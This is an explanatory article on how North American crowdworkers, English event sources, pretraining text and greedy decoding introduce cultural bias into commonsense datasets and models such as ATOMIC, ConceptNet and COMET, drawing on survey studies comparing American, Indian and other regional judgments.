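# Cultural bias in English commonsense models: its sources in North American crowdsourcing and web text, and its effects on outputs

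## What commonsense models are and what cultural bias in them means

Commonsense knowledge is what people take for granted about everyday objects, events and other people, and so seldom state, such as that lemons are sour or that someone who makes a friend's coffee probably means to be kind. A commonsense model is a program that produces such statements on request. The best-known English one, COMET, learned from several hundred thousand short answers that paid online workers wrote about everyday events, and from a large body of English text. Neither source represents the world's population evenly. Cultural bias in such a model is a tendency to present one group's habits as everybody's, or to give more accurate answers about that group than about others.

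### Knowledge that writers leave out

Writers leave out most of what readers can infer. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) gives a three-sentence story in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Readers can infer that John ate the lasagna and that somebody brought him a bill, though the story mentions neither. A program needs knowledge beyond the words of the story to make the same inferences.

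The Yale researcher Roger Schank proposed in *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975) to supply the missing part as "scripts", each a fixed chain of the actions that normally make up a familiar situation. Schank and Abelson's *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) described SAM, a program that used scripts to understand text. Schank's restaurant script, written from the customer's side, has four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. In the last, the customer asks for the check, tips the waitress, goes to the cashier, pays and walks out.

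The tip is a small, early example of cultural bias. Tipping at restaurants is not customary in many countries outside the United States, as Palta and Rudinger (2023) point out in *FORK*, but nothing in the script marks it as American. Schank named only eating and handing over money as the parts that define the script, and he remarked that people cannot be expected to have a script for a situation unfamiliar to them. His theory therefore allowed for restaurants with other customs, though his example did not include any.

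Others shared Schank's assumption that diners leave a tip. Bower and colleagues asked 33 Stanford undergraduates to list about 20 things that people do at a restaurant, and at least a quarter of them wrote "Leave Tip". The students' lists were similar overall. Of 730 actions mentioned, only four were mentioned by just one student, and the frequencies in one half of the group correlated at 0.88 with those in the other half. Bower and colleagues called such norms reliable "at least with a homogeneous group like Stanford undergraduates". That qualification matters for later work too, because people who share a culture will agree on local knowledge as well as universal knowledge, so their agreement doesn't show which kind it is.

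### Triples: ATOMIC, ConceptNet and ATOMIC-2020

Researchers can write only so many scripts by hand. For *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to answer questions about everyday events. They preferred this to mining text because what people write about, and how often, differs systematically from what happens, a mismatch linguists call reporting bias. *ATOMIC* contains 877,108 "triples" built on 24,313 base events.

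A triple has a head (the event), a relation (the kind of question asked about it) and a tail (the answer). ATOMIC has nine relations. Those beginning with "x" concern PersonX, who acts, and those beginning with "o" concern anyone else involved. Sap and colleagues illustrate six of the relations with the event "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee" and the other three with "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment".

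| Relation | What the tail gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | why PersonX does it | wanted to be helpful |
| xNeed | what PersonX must do first | put the coffee in the filter |
| xAttr | how others would describe PersonX | helpful; deferential |
| xEffect | what happens to PersonX | gets thanked |
| xWant | what PersonX wants to do next | adds cream and sugar |
| oReact | how others feel | appreciative; grateful |
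| xReact | how PersonX feels | good (compliment) |
| oEffect | what happens to others | PersonY smiles (compliment) |
| oWant | what others want to do next | compliment PersonX back (compliment) |

Most of this would apply anywhere, but the filter would not, because a household that boils its coffee in a pot doesn't need one. A clearer example is the event "PersonX calls the police". One of its xNeed tails is to dial 911, which is the emergency number in the United States and Canada but the wrong number in most of the world.

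The format makes such tails hard to spot because it doesn't record the place or group in which a triple holds. Sap and colleagues treat the tails as a range of likely answers with no single correct one, so "dial 911" and "dial 112" could both appear under the same head, but users of the collection couldn't tell where each applies. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) describes early commonsense collections as "largely English-centric and culturally neutral", though "culturally neutral" describes their format better than their contents.

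ConceptNet, an older resource, uses the same three-part format for mostly different content. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, describe it as a graph of words and phrases joined by 36 core relations, as in (dog, HasA, tail). Its statements come from volunteers in a project called Open Mind Common Sense, from games designed to collect common knowledge, and from existing reference works. One of these, Wiktionary, supplies 18.1 million of its more than 21 million links. ConceptNet has at least 10,000 entries in each of 83 languages, but this is largely breadth of vocabulary, and including the word for "wedding" in each language adds little information about what happens at weddings. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, find that about 90% of ConceptNet's 3.4 million English triples are either classifications (a mango is a fruit) or facts about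 words, such as synonyms. Sap and colleagues found that ConceptNet and ATOMIC overlap by at most 7% on any relation.

Hwang and colleagues then combined the two in ATOMIC-2020, which has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations: the nine social ones, seven about physical things (bread is used to make french toast) and seven about how events relate to one another (an allergy to cats hinders adopting one). They kept ATOMIC's 877,000 triples, about two thirds of the new total, added some 172,000 from ConceptNet and had workers write the rest. ATOMIC-2020 therefore inherited any assumptions the original ATOMIC workers made about, for example, coffee or the police.

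### How COMET writes new triples

A collection of triples is no help with an event it doesn't contain. *COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) trains a language model on the triples so that it can generate tails for heads that no worker saw.

They started from GPT, a model that had already learned to predict the next word in a large body of English text. This first stage is pretraining. They then wrote out each triple as one string: the words of the head, a symbol for the relation, and the words of the tail. The relation symbols were new to the model and started as random numbers. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the model worked through about 710,000 ATOMIC triples and had to predict each tail from its head and relation. Training adjusts the model's internal weights so as to maximise

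log P(w₁ … wₙ | h, r) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | h, r, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where h is the head, r the relation, and w₁ to wₙ are the words of the tail.

Given the head and relation, the model assigns a probability to every possible first word of the tail. The formula takes the logarithm of the probability assigned to the word the worker wrote. It does the same for each later word, given the words before it, and adds up the results. The sum is zero if the model assigns a probability of 1 to every word the worker wrote. Suppose the head is the coffee event, the relation is xIntent and the worker's tail is "to be helpful". If the model assigns 0.9 to "to", 0.9 to "be" and 0.2 to "helpful", the sum is −1.82. If training raises the probability of "helpful" to 0.6, the sum rises to −0.72.

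The model is trained to reproduce whatever the worker wrote. The formula doesn't measure whether a tail is true, or for whom. Where most workers gave one answer and a few gave another, the model does best by dividing its probability in about the same proportions. The output then depends a good deal on how an answer is chosen from those probabilities. Bosselut and colleagues tried several methods and had Mechanical Turk workers judge the results. The judges accepted 77.5% of the tails produced by "greedy" decoding, which takes the likeliest word at each step, and 86.2% of the tails that people had written. When the researchers asked for ten candidates per question by beam search, which keeps several likely continuations open, acceptance fell to 56.5%, partly because "none" is often the right answer and can appear only once among the ten. Greedy decoding, the best-scoring method, gives a single,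 typical answer, so the output can omit a custom that a minority of workers described even though the training data contain it.

Pretraining also affects what a model outputs. In the ConceptNet version of the experiment, the only training triple about mangoes was that they are used for salsa. The pretrained model generated the statement that a mango is a fruit, while a copy without pretraining generated that it is a spice. Hwang and colleagues later replaced GPT with newer models, including BART, which was pretrained on news, books, stories and web text. Human judges accepted 84.5% of the BART version's tails on ATOMIC-2020, compared with 54.9% for the same network without pretraining.

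Hwang and colleagues suggest from results like these that fine-tuning on triples may teach the model less about the world than about how to express what it already learned in pretraining, which they call learning an "interface". If they are right, cultural bias in COMET should come mainly from English pretraining text, and the crowdworkers should influence little more than the style of the answers. But judges still accepted more than half the outputs of a network trained only on triples, so the workers' answers must contain a fair amount of knowledge themselves. These figures do not show how much of the bias comes from each source. The question is less relevant to newer systems because most large language models now get their commonsense directly from pretraining, as Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for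 Cultural Commonsense*.

### Cultural commonsense and two tests for bias

Shen and colleagues distinguish general commonsense, which most people worldwide share, from cultural commonsense, which members of one group share but members of another may not. For example, it is common sense in China, India and Vietnam that wedding dresses are typically red, but this is false in Italy or France. Visitors bring a gift in Romania, Japan and Russia, but hosts in the United States and Finland don't necessarily expect one. People leave both kinds of knowledge unsaid because they assume others share it, which makes cultural commonsense hard for members of the group to notice.

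Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020), in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, criticized most earlier work for treating commonsense as a "universal monolith". They grant that some events, such as reading a book or breaking a window, do not vary between groups, but weddings do. An American guest would probably set aside a few hours and expect around 100 people, while many Indians would set aside several days and expect several hundred to over a thousand guests. Both expectations are correct, but a model that has to say how long a wedding lasts will give only one answer.

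When does that amount to bias? Palta and Rudinger, who work on question-answering systems, call a system culturally biased if it meets either of two conditions:

1. On questions whose answer depends on culture, it systematically prefers answers that fit one cultural setting.
2. On questions that name the culture, it is systematically more accurate for some cultures than for others.

Their example for the first is "While eating, when does one drink soup?" The answer is before the main dish in the United States and after it in China, and the question mentions neither country. Most of the English models they tested leaned towards the American answer. Adding "in China" to the question makes it an example of the second. A model can fail under one condition and not the other. It might default to American habits but still answer correctly once told that the meal is in China. Another model might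 have no default but lack information about Kenya. COMET mostly operates under the first condition, because a typical ATOMIC head, such as "PersonX drinks coffee", doesn't mention a place.

The first condition is easier to dispute. A question in English may well come from an American, so an American answer could be a sensible guess about the asker. Shen and colleagues reason similarly that someone who asks in Swahili or Japanese which side of the road people drive on probably lives where they drive on the left. But English is a major language in India too, which is why Acharya and colleagues could run their survey there, and a guess about the asker helps only if the user can tell that it is a guess. The argument that the model is guessing about the asker doesn't apply to the second condition, where the question states the country.

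Both conditions depend on the word "systematically". Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, stress that people vary enormously in what they consider commonsensical, so one odd answer from a model proves little about culture. Countries are also a rough stand-in for cultures, as Palta and Rudinger acknowledge. When two annotators from India checked their questions, they agreed on only 76%, and the disagreements were about tipping, which varies across the country. A country label can also be too narrow. An answer marked "US" may be just as true in Canada, and evidence of a preference for American answers does not establish a preference for Western ones.

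Bias can enter or grow at five points in COMET. The first is the crowd workers, who researchers mostly assume were North American, although Sap and colleagues never state where they lived. The second is the events the workers were given, which came from English-language sources such as stories, books and idioms. The third is the pretraining text. The fourth is training, which rewards the model for matching what the workers wrote. The fifth is greedy decoding, which outputs the most likely answer without indicating which country it applies to.

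## The crowdworkers who wrote ATOMIC's answers

If nearly all the workers who wrote ATOMIC's answers lived in one country, ATOMIC records that country's habits as what people typically do, and COMET is trained to reproduce them. People usually assume the workers were North American. This is probably true of most of them, but the published descriptions of ATOMIC don't confirm it.

### The task

Sap and colleagues divided ATOMIC's nine relations among four tasks. One covered intentions and emotional reactions, another what people need beforehand and want afterwards, another effects, and the last PersonX's attributes. Workers saw an event, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", above a short form. They answered questions such as "Does PersonX typically need to do anything before this event?" and said what PersonX would likely want to do next. For five of the relations, workers first had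 to say whether the question applied, since PersonX doesn't cause every event and some events affect nobody else.

Workers typed their answers in their own words. Sap and colleagues rejected a fixed menu of categories because workers would need time to learn a long menu, and even a long one would leave out much of what people know. Free text also let in local details, such as "dial 911", that a menu would probably not have included.

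Up to three workers answered each question about an event, and each could give up to four answers, for a maximum of twelve answers per relation and 108 per event. The 877,108 distinct triples average about 36 per event, or four per relation. At most three people supplied everything ATOMIC contains about what someone must do before making coffee.

A group of three workers is likely to leave out most minorities. Suppose 12% of the available workers lived in India and each question went to three workers at random. The chance that none of the three lived in India would be 0.88³, or about 68%. For a country that supplied one worker in 300, the chance of having no worker from there would be about 99%. A collection of this size would still include a few such answers, but they would be scattered over thousands of events, and COMET's training data would rarely contain two about the same thing.

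The form's use of "typically" also left workers to decide whose behaviour counted. Someone in Ohio and someone in Chennai would each have answered from their own surroundings.

### Where the workers lived

Sap and colleagues' account of the data collection does not give the number of workers or their countries, ages or first languages. A footnote hints that they were in the United States. It compares their pay of more than $12 an hour with a "federal minimum rate of $8/hour", which can only mean the American minimum wage (actually $7.25). This is weak evidence, because a research team in Seattle might well use the American minimum for comparison wherever the workers were.

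ATOMIC's first author, Sap, later included the project in his doctoral thesis, *Positive AI with Social Commonsense Models* (2021). He repeats the description of the data collection almost unchanged, again without giving a location. A later chapter describes Social Bias Frames, a collection of the stereotypes that social media posts imply. For that project, Sap reports that the team accepted only workers in the United States and Canada, 82% of whom were white. The same researchers may have set the same limit for ATOMIC, but Sap doesn't say so in the thesis.

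Many people download ATOMIC from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. On ATOMIC's documentation page there, *Dataset Card for An Atlas of Machine Commonsense for If-Then Reasoning*, the entire entry under "Who are the annotators?" is "Human annotations." The page's discussion of biases warns about violent or outdated events but doesn't mention nationality.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is the best-documented dataset related to ATOMIC, with which it shares two authors. It contains 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday conduct, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", and describes its subject as the norms of English-speaking cultures within North America. The rules were written by 137 Mechanical Turk workers, who averaged over 2,000 each. Of these workers, 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States, and 89% identified as white.

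The vetting may partly explain why the group was so small. Workers had to pass a paid test on the guidelines, then write a trial batch that the researchers read in full. The guidelines relied on American situations. One model answer was that people don't usually need to tip grocery store cashiers, and a worker from a country without much tipping might not see why the rule was needed. Such screening selects for people who already share the researchers' idea of a sensible answer. Sap and colleagues also excluded from ATOMIC workers they judged unreliable, but they don't describe the criteria.

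Asking ATOMIC's creators would probably settle the question about its workers. The public release of Social Chemistry contains no information about individual workers, but *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) obtained their gender, age and income by writing to the dataset's creators. ATOMIC's creators may have kept similar records. Meanwhile, later projects have assumed that existing collections lean Western. Acharya and colleagues call that lean "likely", and *GD-COMET* (2023) presents a "geo-diverse version of COMET", which suggests that the original did not have a worldwide range.

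### Who worked on Mechanical Turk

Without records of ATOMIC's own workers, the next best guide is the make-up of the platform's whole workforce. *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2010) found that about 50% of workers came from the United States and 40% from India. By the first two months of 2016, 80% came from the United States, 16% from India and 4% from all other countries, according to figures in Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study*.

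Pew took those figures from a running survey that Ipeirotis maintained. The most detailed study of the platform, *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018), uses the same survey over a longer period, with 84,511 responses from 39,461 people between March 2015 and July 2017. It reports 75% from the United States, 16% from India, 1.1% from Canada and 0.7% from Great Britain. No other country reached half a percent.

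The 75% and 16% that other researchers often cite from the paper are raw shares, and Difallah and colleagues consider the Indian one too high. They posted a five-cent questionnaire every 15 minutes, and any worker could fill it in once every 30 days. People who like such small jobs came back month after month, while others appeared once or never, so a group whose members are keen on the questionnaire looks larger than it is. Difallah and colleagues estimated from the number of times each person returned that the odds of taking part were 1.46 times higher for Indians than for others, and they concluded that the true Indian share was between 10% and 14%.

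An open task in those years would thus have drawn about four fifths of its workers from North America and perhaps an eighth from India. These shares could change greatly with the time of posting. Americans made up about 90% of the workers active at midnight UTC, which is late afternoon in Seattle, but only about 45% at 10:00 UTC, which is the middle of the night there. The mix of nationalities could also differ between the workers and the answers, because some workers wrote more than others. Difallah and colleagues estimate that some 179,000 people used the platform over the period but that only about 2,450 were available at any moment, because most were seldom active. A few hundred regulars may have written most of ATOMIC, and their nationalities could differ from those of the workers as a whole.

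The platform stayed mostly American partly because the site is available only in English and partly because Amazon restricted sign-ups from abroad in 2012. That restriction probably accounts for part of the fall in the Indian share after 2010. Difallah and colleagues believe that Amazon reversed the policy in 2016, because in May of that year the American share dropped sharply while the Canadian and British shares rose. By mid-2017 the international share was falling back towards its old level.

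The people who post tasks narrow the pool further. In a week of activity that Pew Research Center examined, 19% of all task groups, and 39% of those that academics posted, were open only to US residents. ATOMIC was an academic project, so there is a fair chance that it had this limit. If it did, all the workers would have been in the United States and "North American" would be too broad a description; otherwise, the description would be wrong for perhaps one worker in five.

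Even the American workers were not typical of working Americans. In Pew's survey, 51% had a college degree, compared with 36% of all working adults; 88% were under 50, compared with 66%; and 77% were white, compared with 65%. Differences like these have some effect on answers. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers each judge the same 400 rules of thumb, and workers in cities, or in states that usually vote Democratic, gave higher estimates of how many people would agree with a rule. The effects were small but statistically significant.

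### The same questions put to Americans and Indians

A mostly American pool would do little harm if people elsewhere gave the same answers. To test this, Acharya and colleagues adapted ATOMIC's questions and asked them in India and the United States. They chose these countries partly because both have many Mechanical Turk workers.

The study covered rituals that exist nearly everywhere and have a short English name: births, coming of age, weddings, funerals, New Year and birthdays. It left out Passover, for example, because a Hindu would have nothing to report about it. The form specified a typical wedding "in your society", whereas ATOMIC's form didn't specify a society. Participants said where and when the event takes place, how long it lasts, how many people come and who the important ones are. Then, for each important person, they answered ATOMIC-style questions about what that person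 intends, needs, does and feels.

The study has 77 responses, 39 American and 38 Indian, with at least five for each ritual in each country. As Acharya and colleagues expected, weddings were longer and had far more guests in India. Funerals differed even more in length, with Americans reporting a few hours and Indians reporting 13 days and about twice as many people attending. The other four rituals lasted about equally long in both countries.

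Participants also ranked the important people differently:

| Ritual | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | mother, father, doctor | father, mother, family |
| Coming of age | self, parents, siblings | parents, family, relatives |
| Wedding | bride, groom, bride's mother | bride, groom, groom's mother |
| Funeral | spouse, pastor or priest, parents | father, son, family |
| New Year | spouse, parents, friends | friends, spouse, family |
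| Birthday | self, partner, family | parents, family, relatives |

The answers about the bride come closest to what ATOMIC stores. Americans wrote that she would be busy with planning and dresses, while Indians mentioned the ceremonies and said she might have to get to know the groom's family and possibly the groom himself. An ATOMIC worker in the United States, given the event "PersonX gets married" and asked what PersonX needs to do first, would have been unlikely to answer "meet the groom".

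Acharya and colleagues say they have too few responses for a quantitative study. With five or so answers per ritual and country, one person with an unusual family can move the median. They also picked rituals because rituals vary, whereas most ATOMIC events are everyday acts like drinking coffee, so the results can't show how much of ATOMIC would change with other workers. Part of the funeral gap may also come from the English word "funeral", if Indians counted the whole period of mourning rites and Americans counted only the service.

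The 38 Indian participants recruited on Mechanical Turk do not represent India either. Seventeen gave Tamil as their native language and only seven gave Hindi, which has many times more speakers in the country. Three of the 38 lived in the United States, a smaller share than in some later studies. Among the annotators who collected norms for *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), a test of GPT-4 across cultures, 78.3% of the Indians and 87.5% of the Iranians lived there. Recruiting people by nationality can therefore still produce a dataset written largely in the United States. The Acharya survey does establish that people in different countries answer ATOMIC-style questions differently on at least some subjects.

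### Whose judgments Social Chemistry matches

A much larger test concerns Social Chemistry. It bears on ATOMIC indirectly, because Social Chemistry records what people approve of, while most of ATOMIC records what they do and feel. ATOMIC comes closest to recording approval in the xAttr relation, where workers described PersonX as "helpful" or "deferential".

For this test in *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had new people rate 300 situations from Social Chemistry on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". They recruited unpaid volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves, and collected 11,294 ratings from 612 people. They grouped the volunteers into the cultural regions of the World Values Survey by the country where each had lived longest. They then averaged each region's ratings for each situation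 and correlated the averages with the original workers' labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of judgments rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

They did the same for Delphi, a model built to make moral judgments, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading general model in 2023. The "agreement" column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much people within a region agree with one another. An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance.

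| Region | Ratings | Agreement | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
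| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models "skew Western". For Social Chemistry, the English-speaking region scores highest, as one would expect from the dataset's workers, but the remaining scores don't separate Western regions from the rest. The Confucian region (China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) scores 0.75, well above Protestant Europe at 0.65 and Catholic Europe at 0.64. West and South Asia, which includes India, Israel and Vietnam, scores about the same as the two European regions. "English-speaking" also covers Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, so the figures don't show whether a bias is specifically American or more broadly Anglophone.

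The kind of people who volunteered may explain some of this. The situations were in English, and someone in Seoul who takes English-language personality tests for fun may be closer to American opinion than their neighbours are. Some participants had also moved. People who had lived longest in the Confucian region gave 528 ratings, but those who reported living there at the time gave only 268, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with Social Chemistry. For Latin America, grouping people by current residence instead of longest residence raised the correlation from 0.45 to 0.54. Shifts of that size are nearly as large as many of the gaps between regions.

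Random noise also lowers the correlations for small groups, an effect Santy and colleagues didn't test for. An average of a few ratings is noisier than an average of many, so it correlates less well even where the underlying opinions match. Their results by age suggest that this happened. People in their thirties were the largest age group among Social Chemistry's workers, at 39%, yet volunteers aged 30 to 40 matched the dataset less well (0.66) than those aged 20 to 30 (0.74). The younger group gave 4,066 ratings and the older one 870.

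A rough correction is possible from the published figures. The p-values that Santy and colleagues report (the probability of getting so strong a correlation by chance) imply that the Latin American result rests on about 55 situations and the African-Islamic one on about 65, while the English-speaking result uses nearly all 300. That makes about five ratings per situation for each of the smaller regions and 28 for the English-speaking one. If alpha is taken as the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

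k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

and noise shrinks a correlation by the square root of this number. For Latin America, k is 5 and alpha is 0.33, so the reliability is 0.71 and its square root 0.84. Dividing 0.45 by 0.84 gives 0.53. The same steps raise the African-Islamic figure from 0.54 to about 0.73 and the English-speaking one only from 0.76 to 0.77.

On this estimate, noise accounts for most of the African-Islamic gap but only a small part of the Latin American one. But the estimate treats all disagreement within a region as noise, and some of it must be real. The African-Islamic region runs from Morocco and Nigeria to Turkey and Indonesia, and its alpha of 0.20 may mean that people in those countries hold different views, in which case their average describes none of them. The Latin American figure is also uncertain, because it is based on 55 situations, and it wasn't statistically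 significant by the strict standard that Santy and colleagues applied to their many comparisons.

The evidence is firmer for language than for region. Native English speakers' ratings correlated with Social Chemistry's at 0.76, and everyone else's at 0.62. The second group gave 2,157 ratings, far more than any of the smaller regions, and the same correction raises their correlation only to about 0.67. The original workers' judgments therefore fit native English speakers better, by a moderate margin. The margin might be narrower on ordinary subjects, because Santy and colleagues chose situations on which the original workers had expected people to be evenly split.

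The Delphi and GPT-4 columns also put Latin America at or near the bottom, but they are not fully independent confirmation. All three columns use the same regional averages, so a noisy average lowers the correlations in all three. Delphi correlated best with the Baltic region, at 0.72, but that figure rests on just 140 ratings. GPT-4 correlated at only 0.47 with the African-Islamic region but at 0.72 with participants who described themselves as Muslim, although the two groups gave almost the same number of ratings (316 and 319). The regional labels evidently don't capture whatever accounts for GPT-4's higher correlation with Muslim participants.

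## How events were chosen and answers checked

ATOMIC's workers could describe only the events that Sap and colleagues gave them. The researchers took these events from English text, mostly by selecting common phrases, and had other workers on the same platform judge a sample of the answers. Both steps put customs that few of the text's writers or the judges knew at a disadvantage.

### Where the events came from

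Sap and colleagues define an event as a verb together with the words that complete it, such as "drinks dark roast in the morning". They collected events from short stories, blogs, Google Ngrams (counts of phrases in English books) and Wiktionary's list of idioms. They don't report how many came from each source, but the numbers can be estimated from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, *Event2Mind* (Rashkin, Sap and colleagues, 2018). *Event2Mind* used the same kinds of source and the same thresholds for a collection of intentions and emotional reactions. It has 24,716 events, only 403 more than ATOMIC.

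| Source in Event2Mind | Rule for inclusion | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | at least 5 occurrences | 13,627 | 55% |
| English books | among the 10,000 most frequent | 7,066 | 29% |
| Blogs | at least 100 occurrences | 2,130 | 9% |
| Wiktionary idioms | all verb idioms | 1,916 | 8% |

The short stories also came from Mechanical Turk. For *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) paid 932 workers there to write 49,255 five-sentence stories about everyday life. If ATOMIC's mix of sources was like Event2Mind's, Mechanical Turk workers supplied more than half of its events as well as all of its answers.

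Mostafazadeh and colleagues don't say where the writers lived. The writers could choose any topic, but the sample stories in their instructions seem to have American settings. In one, a hurricane destroys the Smith family's beach house. In another, a middle-school girl cheats on an exam and her parents ground her for a month. The writers' stories include a man who buys his girlfriend funnel cakes at a carnival before he proposes, and a student who runs up a $10,000 debt on his first credit card.

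A threshold of five is easier to reach for customs that many of the writers share. Suppose that Americans wrote 80% of the stories (about 39,400) and Indians 12% (about 5,900), roughly in line with the platform's workforce at the time. A phrase that only Americans use would then need to appear in one of every 7,900 of their stories, compared with one in 1,200 for a phrase that only Indians use. For a country with one story in 300, the figure would be one in 33. A single prolific writer could reach the threshold alone, because it counts occurrences rather than authors, and one worker wrote 3,057 of the stories.

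Rashkin and colleagues added all of the roughly 2,000 English verb idioms they found in Wiktionary, however rare. A phrase about a particular dish, by contrast, had to be common to enter the list.

Counting phrases also brings back the reporting bias that Sap and colleagues tried to avoid by having people write the answers. *Commonsense resources*, a set of tutorial slides from the University of Washington, cites a study of four large text collections in which murdering was mentioned four times as often as exhaling. The stories probably reduce this bias because their writers had to describe realistic everyday life, but they reflect the everyday lives of those writers.

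Acharya and colleagues picked their six rituals with the help of a scholarly classification rather than text counts, so the list didn't depend on how often English writers mention funerals. But choosing by hand is slow, and six events are far fewer than 24,000.

### How a rare object becomes a blank

Sap and colleagues replaced a verb's object with a blank when the two didn't occur together often enough, so "drinks dark roast in the morning" would become "drinks ___ in the morning". Rashkin and colleagues give "PersonX eats pasta for dinner" as an example of a phrase common enough to keep whole. With a less common food, the phrase would become "PersonX eats ___ for dinner".

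To see how the procedure would handle a dish that few of the writers know, suppose a story contains the sentence "Wanjiru cooks ugali for dinner". Ugali is a stiff maize porridge, a staple in Kenya and Tanzania.

1. PersonX replaces the name, which gives "PersonX cooks ugali for dinner".
2. This phrase occurs fewer than five times in the stories, so a blank replaces the dish: "PersonX cooks ___ for dinner".
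3. Other rare dishes leave the same phrase behind, and together they make it common enough to keep.
4. Workers say what PersonX needs to do before cooking ___ for dinner. They might well write "buy ingredients", but they have no reason to write "boil water for the maize flour".

The first step also removes a clue, since a worker who saw the name Wanjiru might have pictured a Kenyan kitchen.

A shorter phrase could be dropped, because Rashkin and colleagues kept only phrases with two to four content words, not counting blanks, people or small words like "for". "PersonX cooks ___ for dinner" has two content words, "cooks" and "dinner". "PersonX cooks ugali" would become "PersonX cooks ___", which has only one, and would be dropped. Neither team reports what happened to any particular dish, so the number of objects ATOMIC lost this way is unknown.

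Answers tend to be vague when an event has a blank in place of an object. The sample entry on Hugging Face's page for ATOMIC is "PersonX uses PersonX's ___ to obtain", and workers gave the reasons "to have an advantage", "to fulfill a desire" and "to get out of trouble". These would fit almost any object in any country, so they contain little information. About 22% of the events in Event2Mind have a blank. The rest name their objects, but because of the thresholds, most are objects that English writers mention often.

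For ATOMIC-2020, Hwang and colleagues showed workers the events with blanks and asked for two to four common objects or people that would make sense in each blank. For "PersonX catches ___ in the act", for example, workers gave "cheater", "burglar" and "mouse". This produced about 33,000 triples. Workers wrote whatever was common to them, so their answers did not restore the objects that the earlier step had removed. In the invented example, a worker in Ohio would be more likely to write "spaghetti" than "ugali".

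Workers could also reject events that puzzled them. The Event2Mind form first asked whether the event made enough sense to answer questions about, and workers who said no skipped the rest. They rated 91% of the events as valid. Hwang and colleagues gave workers a similar option when asking for short stories around an event. The option is sensible for garbled phrases, but workers could also have used it for customs they had never heard of, and the published figures don't separate these two reasons.

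Generic events apply in more places. Bauer, Tischer and Bansal (2023), in *Social Commonsense for Explanation and Cultural Bias Discovery*, used a program to find the ATOMIC events closest to a given text, then checked a sample of the matches by hand. The events fitted 77% of statements from English-language interviews in Ugandan villages, compared with 58% of tweets about Hurricanes Irma, Harvey and Maria. Many of ATOMIC's events therefore describe things that people in a Ugandan village also do. The difference between the two figures doesn't mean that ATOMIC suits Uganda better than the United States, because tweets are probably harder to match than plain statements about daily life.

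Such a match can be loose. In one of their examples, a villager explains that selling a harvest at the market will keep the children in school, and the program matches this with "PersonX sells ___ to the public". The match is correct but leaves out the crop and the school fees. ATOMIC's descriptions of PersonX for this event include "influential" and "professional", which would suit a shop owner better than a small farmer.

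### What ATOMIC-2020 kept from ConceptNet

Hwang and colleagues kept 172,000 of ConceptNet's 3.4 million English triples, or about 5%. They dropped triples with a low reliability weight, dictionary facts such as synonyms, loose links such as "related to", and classifications such as a tortilla being a flatbread. They then removed geographic facts, such as Shenzhen being in China. They preferred knowledge that people gain from experience over plain facts, and general knowledge over highly specific knowledge.

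Dropping the location of Shenzhen loses little cultural knowledge, but dropping the classifications could matter more. Hwang and colleagues thought a language model could easily recover these from its pretraining. That is surely right for tortillas, but less certain for foods that English text seldom mentions. A preference for general knowledge also makes any statement that holds in only one country less likely to be kept. Hwang and colleagues don't report how many of the discarded triples concerned particular cultures, but the loss may have been small, since most of the 3.4 million were vocabulary.

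Workers did review some triples one by one, partly to remove another kind of bias, prejudiced descriptions of people. The review covered three relations: what things are like, what they can do and what motivates an action. It can catch insulting triples, but it can't add customs that the collection lacks.

### American details in the published examples

Sap et al., Hwang et al. and Acharya et al. give examples of events or answers that are specific to one culture, but none of them count how many there are.

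The clearest example is still "PersonX calls the police", for which PersonX "needs to dial 911". The event could happen in any country, but the answer is American. The thresholds and blanks applied only to events, so the procedure could remove a Kenyan dish from an event but could not remove an American telephone number from an answer. Other answers to the same event describe PersonX as "lawful" and "responsible". These words could be cultural too, since someone who lives where people avoid the police might choose different ones, but that is harder to check than a telephone number.

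The instructions for ATOMIC-2020 also contain American details. Hwang and colleagues asked workers for reasons why a plan might fail, and gave the example of a person who wants to fly to Florida for a vacation but can't. Their sample reasons include having no vacation time left and reports of a vicious flu in Florida. Workers often model their answers on such samples, so the example may have steered some of them towards American situations.

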